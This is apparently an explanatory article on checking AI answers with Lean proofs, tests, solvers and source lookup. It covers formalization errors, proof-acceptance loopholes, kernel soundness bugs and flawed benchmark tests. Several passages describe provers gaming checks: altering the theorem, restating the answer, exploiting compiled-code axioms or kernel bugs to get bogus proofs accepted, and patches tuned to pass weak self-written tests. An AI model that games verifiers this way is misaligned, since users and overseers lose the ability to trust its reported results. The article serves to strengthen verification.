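In one problem from the study, the task is to find how many children can share 12 sweets if each child gets 4. The answer is 3. The translator wrote a formal statement that only required the answer to divide 12, leaving out the 4 sweets per child. Lean accepts a proof for 3, because 12 = 3 × 4, and also for 6, because 12 = 6 × 2. It rejects 5, which doesn't divide 12. Both proofs are valid, but they only show that 3 and 6 are divisors of 12.

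A formalization is faithful if the formal statement means the same as the original question. When a question has only one answer, a faithful statement can be proved for only one value. If the checker accepts proofs for two different values, the formalization is wrong. A program can run this test without an answer key or a judge. To make the test more effective, Lin and colleagues gave the prover a larger reward during training when one proof worked for two different values.

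The test covered translations by three models with downloadable weights. Lean accepted at least one value for 46% of the statements and two different values for 5.4%, so about one in eight statements with an accepted answer was demonstrably wrong. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, that share was at least about half. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's translations, the test flagged 11 of 626 problems, or 1.8%.

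Across all of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the test flagged 225 statements from the three weaker translators. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra judged these translations and agreed that 187 were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. When told that two different values had been proved for the same statement, both models changed their verdict on all 17. The follow-up question strongly encouraged this change, so the new verdicts are weak evidence that the translations were unfaithful. The two proofs are much better evidence, as long as the original question has only one answer.

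The test misses many errors. If the translator had written 3 sweets per child instead of 4, only the wrong answer 4 would have a proof, and the test would not detect the mistake. The program also has to keep searching after it finds the first proof, which takes more computation.

### How often translations are wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured translation errors on 227 theorems, rather than questions, from university textbooks. The models only had to translate the theorems. An agent built on GPT-5.2 could look up definitions in Lean's library and revise its translation after error messages. For 87.2% of the theorems, it produced statements that compile, meaning that Lean accepts them as well formed. But only 57.7% also got at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

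Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but failed this grading. The majority judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful, so real errors account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures. An expert also checked 70 translations that had passed and found 3 wrong. Together, the reviews imply that about 30% of the compiling translations were wrong.

Some of the errors are hard to spot. One theorem states that if a set of matrices contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each, it also contains the identity matrix, which leaves other matrices unchanged when multiplied by them. The translation looks almost identical to the original. But Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition and still lacks the identity. The three human reviewers gave this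 translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

This error would do limited harm in answer selection. The formal statement is false, so it has no valid proof and the system would fall back on the vote. Translations that are too easy to prove, such as the sweets statement, are more dangerous. In an extreme case, the statement's assumptions contradict each other, so anything can be proved from them. Zhang and colleagues found such statements in the output of the weaker systems, along with some that are true regardless of the theorem they were meant to translate.

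Giving the agent Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by an average of 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that failed the grading. A model can often remove an error message by changing what the statement means. Of the runs that took one or two steps, 82.9% ended in an accepted translation, compared with 11.5% of runs that took 19 to 24. Harder theorems also take longer, but a long repair is a good reason for an extra check either way.

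Newer models seem to make far fewer errors. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced compiling translations for 94.3% and 96.0% of the theorems. GPT-5.2, the only judge in this test, rejected 54 of these translations. Claude Opus 5.5, which could run Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors. Most of the other rejections were misjudgments by GPT-5.2, which in one case gave essentially identical translations a 10 and a 2. It gave different grades to the two translations in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

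The review missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human verdicts, and Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, these weaknesses are too small to explain the contrast with the older agent, where four out of five rejections were real errors.

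It also shows why a judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Suppose a share e of the compiling translations is wrong, and the judge rejects a share f of the faithful ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, 79% of the translations it rejects are actually wrong when 30% of all translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% of all translations are wrong. So if a system upgrades its translator but keeps its old judge, most of the translations it rejects may be correct.

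### Finding translation errors

Models are still poor at finding every error in a translation. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had experts link each phrase of 460 mathematical statements to the corresponding part of a formal version and mark the mismatches. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at finding mismatches, found all of them in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. Finding every mismatch is harder than noticing that something is wrong, but a translator needs the details to make repairs.

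Experts also miss errors. One theorem in this study holds for vector spaces over the real or the complex numbers, a convention that the textbook sets out earlier. The version in ProofNet, an expert-curated benchmark, covered only the complex numbers until other experts corrected it. A reviewer who had only the theorem and its translation could easily have missed the error. When Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text, the best model recognized only 28.2% of the cases in which the available information was not enough to judge the translation.

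Lean can help check a translation by testing what follows from it. For example, the sweets question implies that there are more than two children. A translation that requires 4 times the answer to be 12 also implies this, but one that only requires the answer to be a divisor of 12 doesn't, since 1 is also a divisor. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a model generate many such test statements. A program then checks which of them follow from the translation and which imply it. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of original and formal statements, this method detected 89.6% of the wrong translations, compared with 63.3% for a judge model, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. Models write the test statements and translate them into Lean, so their misreadings can affect the results.

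A simpler precaution is to have two models translate the question independently, then search for a Lean proof that the two translations are equivalent. Failure to find a proof is weak evidence of a problem. When Zhang and colleagues compared translations of the same theorem that had all passed the grading, an automatic search proved only 113 of 183 pairs equivalent. Even a proof of equivalence doesn't rule out that both models misread the question in the same way.

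### Checking an agent's reasoning

A proof of the final answer doesn't show that the agent's own reasoning was sound, because the prover may have reached the answer in a different way. This doesn't matter for selecting an answer, but it does if users will rely on the explanation or the system must find which step went wrong.

Translating the reasoning itself creates another problem, because the translating model may correct errors that Lean should catch. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, altered single numbers, symbols or steps in written proofs and had seven models translate them. In one example, a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the edit changes the 14 to 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, so that Lean can reject the step. The models often restored the original instead, in which case Lean would certify a corrected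 proof that the agent never wrote.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) breaks a written proof into small steps and translates the suspicious ones into Lean separately. The system uses Lean's result only if a model finds that the formal version preserves the step's assumptions, objects and conclusion. It has to test steps separately because a strong prover might otherwise reach the end of an argument while bypassing a faulty step. On 350 olympiad problems, the system correctly located the first error, or recognized that there was none, 81.43% of the time, compared with 72.29% for GPT-5.4 judging the proofs directly.

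### Loopholes in accepting a proof

Even if the translation is faithful, a proof can pass without establishing the theorem. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof so that they can work on other parts first. It warns about the theorem that contains "sorry", but a theorem elsewhere that depends on it still gets the check marks that indicate success. Users can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so someone could add the desired answer as an axiom and then prove it in one line.

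A Lean command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and an unfinished proof appears in the list as an extra one. A program can therefore catch both unfinished proofs and added axioms by rejecting any proof that depends on an axiom outside the standard three.

A prover that fills in the answer itself can also pass the check by restating the question. Asked which real numbers satisfy x² = 4, it can write "the set of all real x with x² = 4", and Lean will accept it because the two sets are trivially the same. Lin and colleagues prevent this by letting the prover propose only whole numbers and decimals. For other kinds of answer, the designer has to specify an acceptable form, such as an explicit list of numbers.

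A prover may also change the statement and prove the new version. One of the untrained provers in Lin and colleagues' study did this often, so the system has to compare the theorem in the finished proof with the original template.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got Lean 4.33.1 to accept a bogus proof of the theorem that fits on one screen. The theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The bogus proof uses an option that runs a calculation as compiled code, which is faster, and accepts the result through an extra axiom. For one unusual operation on text, the compiled code returned the whole text, although by Lean's own definition the result should be empty. This mismatch yields a contradiction, from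 which anything can be proved. The kernel had no bug, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code.

Lean's guide distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that try to trick the system. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the malicious ones. This makes sense, since a prover trained to get proofs accepted may learn to exploit any weakness it finds. The guide describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

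| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts the theorem without warnings | Catches invalid steps and gaps in the theorem itself |
| List of axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs elsewhere, added axioms and reliance on compiled code |
| lean4checker, which runs stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches code that slipped a theorem past the kernel |
| Comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment and checks it outside | Stops harmful code and detects a changed statement |

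Rute (2025) had proposed a similar tool on a Lean discussion forum in May 2025. It would recheck exported proofs in a trusted kernel and track their axioms without relying on Lean's own axiom-tracking command, which might have bugs.

### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026, people found two bugs in Lean's kernel within a week. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), this bug let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was not affected.

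The other bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The disproof contained no "sorry" but exploited a gap in how the kernel checked certain nested data types. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers say they pushed a fix within an hour, in an account quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

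This bug could be exploited even with comparator, which used only the official kernel. An independent checker named nanoda didn't have the bug, but it had a different one, since fixed. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Running two checkers is still much safer than running one, because a mistake that gets past one by accident will rarely get past the other, but running two offers less protection against a proof designed to fool both.

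As with voting models, the benefit of adding a second checker depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean's official kernel. Its code derives directly from that kernel, so it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs, as Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* points out. A checker written from scratch is more likely to catch errors that the official kernel misses.

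Developers have since written many more checkers. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, in languages from Rust to COBOL. The site runs them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel and several independent checkers got every proof right. The fastest of these checkers was about 30 times as fast as the official kernel on Lean's main mathematical library, so the time a second check takes is no longer much of an obstacle. The tests can't rule out bugs that nobody has thought of, but for ordinary questions a wrong answer is more likely to come from a wrong translation. Lin and colleagues attribute the wrong values that Lean accepted in their study to translations, not to the kernel.

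### What machine-checked proofs can cover

The modest success rates in Lin and colleagues' study reflect the small provers they used, since Lean can handle far larger proofs. Trail of Bits reports that Anthropic has completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The arena's valid proofs include a 1.5-gigabyte file named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which describe fluid flow, and the official kernel checks it in about 11 minutes.

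People can trust such a result without reading all 13 million lines, but they have to check the statement and the definitions it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement fits on one line and mathematicians have known it for centuries. A system that answers users' questions usually needs much shorter proofs, but it has to translate each new question into a formal statement. A person reviewing one of its proved answers should therefore spend most of their time comparing the formal statement with the question.

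## Checking answers by running code and looking up sources

Few questions come with a formal statement to prove, but a system can often run something or look something up. A check of this kind covers only part of what makes an answer right:

| Check | A pass shows that | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
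| Recomputation | The arithmetic is right | Whether the formula and the inputs fit the question |
| Simulation | The answer fits the simulated process, within sampling error | Whether that process matches the question |
| Database query | The stored records agree with the answer | Whether the records are complete and current, and whether the query fits the question |
| Web or document search | Some source agrees with the answer | Whether the source is right, current and about the same thing |

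A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) describes a task in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The new code had to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text, so a correct patch (a change to the code) converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

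Similarly, recomputing an answer can miss an error. Suppose an agent calculates that 1,000 euros at 5% interest grow to 1,500 in ten years. Running its formula again gives the same number, but the formula leaves out compound interest, which would bring the total to 1,629. A second program catches the mistake only if its author works from the question instead of the agent's formula.

A simulation can settle the coin question from the first section. The program tosses 10,000 pairs of coins and keeps the 5,000 or so in which the first coin lands heads. The share of these with two heads will almost always fall between 0.48 and 0.52, which rules out a quarter and a third, but the sample is too small to distinguish 0.50 from 0.505. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) adds that a numerical check can confirm a false claim by luck if it runs with only one seed, the number that starts the random number generator.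 The run is therefore worth repeating with several seeds.

### Retrying against an imperfect checker

Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. A share pt of all attempts is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

On a hard problem, 10% of attempts might be right (p = 0.1), and the checker might accept 95% of right answers (t = 0.95) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). Of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and the checker accepts 95 of them. The other 900 are wrong and it accepts 45. So 95 of the 140 accepted answers are right, or 68%, even though the checker makes a mistake on only one attempt in twenty. Raising t to 1 would increase this to just 69%, while halving f would increase it to 81%.

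A system might keep generating attempts until one passes. Each new attempt passes with probability 0.14, whatever happened before, and any attempt that passes is right with probability 0.68. Retrying produces more accepted answers, but they are no more reliable:

| Attempts allowed | Questions with an accepted answer | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
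| 10 | 78% | 53% | 25% |
| 30 | 99% | 67% | 32% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a general formula for the probability of accepting a correct answer within n attempts. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the check passes correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. An attempt then passes with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f, and the formula is (pt/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n), which never exceeds pt/s.

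Retrying makes accepted answers less reliable when easy and hard questions are mixed. Suppose p is 0.5 on half of the questions and 0.01 on the rest, with the same checker. After one attempt, 87% of the accepted answers are right, because nearly all of them are answers to easy questions. With unlimited attempts, every hard question also gets an accepted answer, usually a wrong one, and the share of accepted answers that are right drops to 56%.

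In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) scored the programs accepted on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. They counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for extra attempts.

The rate f also depends on which model makes the mistakes. Iyengar compared HumanEval's original tests with a more thorough set and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small, weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Presumably the stronger model's mistakes are subtler. Its accepted programs can still be more reliable, because more of its programs are correct before testing. If the weaker model is right 10% of the time, the stronger one is right 90% of the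 time, and the tests accept every correct program, then 88% of the weaker model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the stronger model's.

In this example, the stronger model is right 90% of the time on a single unchecked attempt, and the weaker model cannot match that however many times it retries. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o. In practice, this means designers need to measure f again after every change of model.

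### How often code that passes is still wrong

Most audits use SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code, and the benchmark runs hidden tests from the developers' fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which software engineers screened for problems.

Audits have used different methods to find wrong patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared how patches behaved with how the developers' fix behaved. *UTBoost* (2025) and *SWE-ABS* used extra tests written by models. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a similar collection for training agents. It counted a patch as wrong only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both judged it wrong and a test program demonstrated the fault.

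| Audit | Passing patches | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 877 from three systems | 11.0% (estimate) |
| *UTBoost* | 584, all on 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 systems | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 from one small model | 26.1% |

These figures are shares of accepted answers, so they depend on the agents as well as the tests, and the small model probably explains part of the last figure. Two of the figures may also be too low. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, notes that the 11.0% is based on a manual inspection of 77 suspicious patches. Inspectors judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide on the other 51, and the estimate does not count those as wrong. In SWE-Gym, another 37.3% of the passing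 patches remained undecided.

The errors are frequent enough to change rankings. Yu and colleagues' stricter tests lowered the leading system's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it to fifth place.

Maintainers may also reject a patch that passes its tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 patches by models from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. They objected to bugs as well as style.

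### How often tests reject correct code

One task in SWE-bench Verified asks for a fix to a date form that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions, so a patch that stops the crash but returns something else fails.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two models look for tests that require details the task description doesn't state. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro (35%). On 206 tasks already known to have either sound or overly strict tests, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

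Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified. When they reran 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% passed. Not all of these patches are right, because looser tests also let more wrong patches through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of 417 failed patches passed.

Human reviewers found a similar problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, mostly tests that check for requirements the task doesn't state. The flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 27.4% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken by one method and 34.1% by another, but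 these figures also include tasks with misleading descriptions or tests that are too weak.

Zhang and colleagues found that 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%) in SWE-Gym, which had less human screening, had a test that rejects a correct fix. In each case, a model wrote an alternative fix that followed the description, and the tests rejected it. Models also judged whether the alternative was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the disputed test requirements and agreed in 33 cases that the task had left the detail open.

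These figures are shares of tasks. The share of correct patches that fail can be much smaller, because an agent that happens to return "0-0-0", for example, still passes. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 rejected patches, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. That sample is too small to establish how often tests reject correct code, but it is a reason not to read 55% as that rate.

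Overly strict tests are most common on tasks where every attempt fails. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of the tasks that a small model failed in all eight attempts had an overly strict test, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. So if all candidates fail, a system should treat the tests as a possible cause too. Developers tend to blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the project's own checkers, 24 of which rejected correct work and 2 of which accepted wrong work. The developers had first blamed the model for all but one of these faults.

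### Tests that agents write themselves

Outside benchmarks, new tasks rarely come with tests, so agents often write their own. Running these tests works better than having an agent reread its code. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that a check catches more when it examines the work in a different form, such as test results or a screenshot.

Language models can write good tests. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) describes a system that writes tests from bug reports. On 63.0% of 449 tasks, its test failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), generated tests detected 69% of 29 real bugs, while existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. That comparison somewhat favors the models because the human-written tests were general-purpose.

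But an agent can make the same mistake in both its answer and its test. An agent that takes the coin question to mean "at least one coin landed heads" answers one third. If it then writes a simulation to check this answer, it will keep every pair with at least one head and again get about one third.

Language models can write less reliable tests when they see the code first. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes models that assume faulty code behaves as intended and write tests that pass only if the fault is present. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that write both code and tests with little human involvement.

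Even occasional misunderstandings shared by an answer and its test make accepted answers much less reliable. Suppose that in the earlier example, 30% of wrong answers come from a misreading that is also built into the test, so they all pass, and the test accepts 5% of the other wrong answers. Then f is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 68% to 24%.

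*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured how often patches that pass such tests are wrong, using the same 449 tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test failed the benchmark's tests (21.8%). With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 did (33.0%). Given the audits above, flaws in the benchmark may explain some of these failures.

Having Claude revise its patches until they passed the generated test helped very little. Another 22 patches passed the generated tests after revision, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's tests. In one task, Django had to display stored data in JSON, a common text format. The generated test contained one simple example. The revised code handled that example but showed an empty placeholder for any data that JSON cannot represent, while the benchmark's test requires the data itself. Hiding the generated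 test from Claude and telling it only whether it had passed did not solve the problem, since 13 of the 18 patches that passed after revision failed the benchmark's tests.

Generated tests also tend to miss unusual cases. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 14,320 tests written by four models. The tests concentrated on normal inputs, leaving odd values and error conditions unchecked, and 19.7% did not run successfully. Filtering with generated tests can also discard many correct answers. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, 47.8% of the patches that passed generated tests were correct, but the filter rejected 80% of the correct patches.

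### Making the tests better

The extra tests of Yu and colleagues come from a procedure that attacks the existing ones:

1. A model writes additional tests and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the developers' fix.
2. A program traces which lines of code the fix affects, and the model writes tests for lines that no test has run yet.
3. A model writes patches that are wrong on purpose but still pass. It then writes tests that reject them.

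This strengthened the tests on 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 2% for *UTBoost*, which only has a model write more tests. But stricter tests can easily become unfair. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of them because those tests were tied to the original fix. Zhang and colleagues were more careful and kept a new test only if every patch not labelled wrong passed it, but their tests caught only a quarter of the known wrong patches.

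Both methods need a correct fix to start from, which a system in ordinary use doesn't have. Such a system can still generate unusual inputs and check for failures, such as crashes, that would be wrong under any reading of the task. Opad, an older tool that Wu and colleagues discuss, checks for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but adding it to a repair system led to only one more correctly repaired bug.

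A system with several candidates can also run all of them on the same inputs and compare the results. In the password task, trying a number as the password would separate the patches that convert it to text from those that don't. This doesn't require knowing the expected result, because any difference is a reason to look more closely. Like a vote, the comparison misses an error that every candidate shares, such as omitting the conversion.

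The 2025 study of "solved issues" gives an idea of how much such comparisons find, although it compared patches with the developers' fix instead of with one another. Of the 877 passing patches, 260 behaved differently from the fix on some generated input. The developers' full set of tests, including those the benchmark does not use, had missed 215 of these. A difference does not always settle whether a patch is wrong, since 51 of the 77 inspected patches remained undecided.

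When a test is too strict, the best fix may be to change the task description. Zhang and colleagues repaired 184 tasks, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to the description. The small model then solved each task in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. On one task, adding one sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

### Looking up facts

To check a factual answer, a system typically splits it into separate claims, searches for sources on each one, and has a model decide whether the passages it finds support the claim. Although the sources come from outside the models, a model still has to interpret them, so looking up sources is a less independent check than running tests on code.

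The result of a database query depends on how someone translates the question into it. For example, "How many customers cancelled in March?" could mean requests received in March or contracts that ended in March. An empty result may mean that there are no matching records or that the query contains a misspelled name.

Missing sources are the most common difficulty with obscure claims. Suppose a claim is true with probability 0.8, and the search finds a supporting source for 70% of true claims and 5% of false ones. By the formula above, finding a supporting source raises the probability to 98%. Finding none lowers it to 56%, so the claim is still more likely to be true than false. A system that rejects every claim without a source would discard 30% of the true ones.

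A source that was accurate when written can support an answer that is now wrong. For example, if a search finds a contract but not the amendment that extended its deadline, the contract will support the old date. The system should record when each source appeared and what period it describes. For facts that change, such as prices, laws or office holders, it should also search for later changes.

Other sources are on the right topic but do not support the claim. A trial may have found that a drug helps people over 65, while the answer says that it helps adults. The wording is nearly the same, so a model that looks for similar text may accept the source. Systems can reduce this error by requiring the exact passage and comparing its group, quantity, date and any qualifications with the claim separately. The passage also gives a human reviewer something short to check.

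Popular falsehoods are harder to catch because many pages repeat them. If the search finds support for half of the false claims instead of 5%, a supporting source raises the probability in the example only from 80% to 85%. The models may have learned the falsehood from the same pages, so the search would repeat their mistake. Ten pages that copy one press release provide no more evidence than one, so a system should trace claims to their origin before counting sources.

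## What to do when a tool gives no verdict

A check can end without confirming or refuting an answer. A proof search may run out of time, a search for sources may come back empty, or a question may be too vague to translate into logic. A system should record why each check was inconclusive, because the remedy depends on the cause. A longer time limit may help a proof search that was nearly finished, but it won't make a vague question clearer.

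### Results other than true and false

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, offers a tool named Automated Reasoning checks that distinguishes several of these causes. A company supplies a document such as a staff handbook, and the tool turns it into formal rules for testing a chatbot's answers. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models translate the question and answer into logic, and an SMT solver compares the translation with the rules. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* describes seven possible results, and AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a response to each:

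| Result | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | Employees get parental leave after one year. The answer grants it to someone with 18 months of service. | Send the answer |
| INVALID | The rule is the same, but the answer grants leave after 3 months. | Rewrite the answer, or block it if rewriting fails |
| SATISFIABLE | Employees must also submit form HR-101. The answer mentions only the user's two years of service. | Add the missing condition, or ask the user about it |
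| IMPOSSIBLE | The user claims to work both full-time and part-time. | Ask the user to clarify, then look for conflicting rules |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The user asks "Can they take leave?" without saying who "they" are. | Ask the user |
| TOO_COMPLEX | A very long answer makes hundreds of connected claims about benefits. | Split the answer, or tell the user that it is unverified |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The user asks about the weather. | Send the answer unchecked, or use another safeguard |

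Only VALID and INVALID are verdicts. The solver checks whether a claim can be true, given the premises and rules, and whether it can be false. The result is VALID if the claim can only be true and INVALID if it can only be false. It is SATISFIABLE if the claim can be either, because the rules don't settle it, and IMPOSSIBLE if the claim can be neither, because the premises or the rules contradict each other. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* defines the four results in much the same way.

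A system that runs only one of these queries can mistake a refuted claim for an open one. In an example from *Sequent-Prover* (2026), the claim is that Tom will rent at a place called the Olive Garden. Tom rents only if the deposit is below $1,500, but the deposit is at least the monthly rent of $2,000. A small Qwen model checked only whether the claim could be false, found that it could, and answered "uncertain". A model trained for such tasks also checked whether the claim could be true and found that it could not, so the correct answer was "false".

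A SATISFIABLE result can also reveal a gap in the rules. Suppose the formal rule is that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for leave. The rule doesn't cover anyone else, so an answer that grants leave after 3 months would be SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID. The handbook presumably means that only employees who meet both conditions are eligible, so the formal version has to exclude everyone else. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* uses a similar case to show how tests can expose a missing rule.

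Other inconclusive results come from the tool's limits. AWS's rules can use numbers, true-or-false values and fixed lists of options, but not free text. AWS therefore recommends ordinary code for tasks such as checking whether a password meets requirements.

Some solvers return only approximate results. Suppose the claim is that x² + 0.0001 is always positive. A counterexample would need x² + 0.0001 ≤ 0, which is impossible. But a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 may accept any x for which the left side is at most 0.001, such as x = 0. This result doesn't refute the claim, because x = 0 satisfies the inequality only within the solver's tolerance.

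Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can settle every case. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) describes a system that checks translations of questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. A model translates each question twice, and the system tries to prove in Lean that both queries give the same result on every possible database. No program can do this for every pair of queries, but many pairs have short proofs, so an inconclusive result doesn't mean that a particular pair can't be settled.

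### Why "no proof found" is weak evidence

Suppose a vote picks the right answer on 70% of questions. A prover finds an accepted proof for half of the right answers and, because of faulty translations, for 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 winning answers, 700 are right, and 350 of those get a proof. Of the 300 wrong answers, 3 get a proof. Of the 647 answers without a proof, 350 are right. A failed search therefore lowers the probability that an answer is right from 0.70 to 0.54, while a successful one raises it to 0.99.

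In general, if an answer is right with probability q, and the prover succeeds on a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, an answer without a proof is right with probability

q(1 − t) / (q(1 − t) + (1 − q)(1 − f)).

The value of t makes a large difference. With q = 0.70 and f = 0.01, the results are:

| Share of right answers that the prover can prove | Probability that an unproved answer is right |
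|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 2% |

A failed search is strong evidence against an answer only if the prover rarely fails on correct ones. A designer can estimate t, the share of correct answers that the prover proves, by testing it on questions with known answers, but these have to resemble the real ones. If they are easier, the prover will probably find more proofs, so the estimate of t will be too high and a failed search on a real question will seem like stronger evidence against the answer than it is.

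The unproved cases also tend to be the harder ones, where the vote is less reliable. Suppose that on some type of question the vote is right only 45% of the time, compared with 70% overall, and the prover succeeds on 10% of right answers. A failed search then lowers the probability that the voted answer is right by only two or three percentage points, but that probability was already far below 70%. A designer should therefore measure the vote's accuracy on unproved cases separately before relying on it for them.

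### Giving the tool more time

Raising the time limit is the simplest remedy because the question, the translation and the tool all stay the same. It helps if the tool was close to an answer, but often it wasn't. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026), GPT-5 designed state machines from formal specifications and the program nuXmv checked them, with a shared limit of ten minutes for both steps. The researchers reran 41 checks that had timed out, giving each a full ten minutes for checking alone, and all 41 timed out again.

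Giving the tool more time may not help. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a program that determines whether one algebraic equation implies another. Its proof search limits the size and number of intermediate expressions. If a proof exceeds either limit, the search will not find it, however long it runs.

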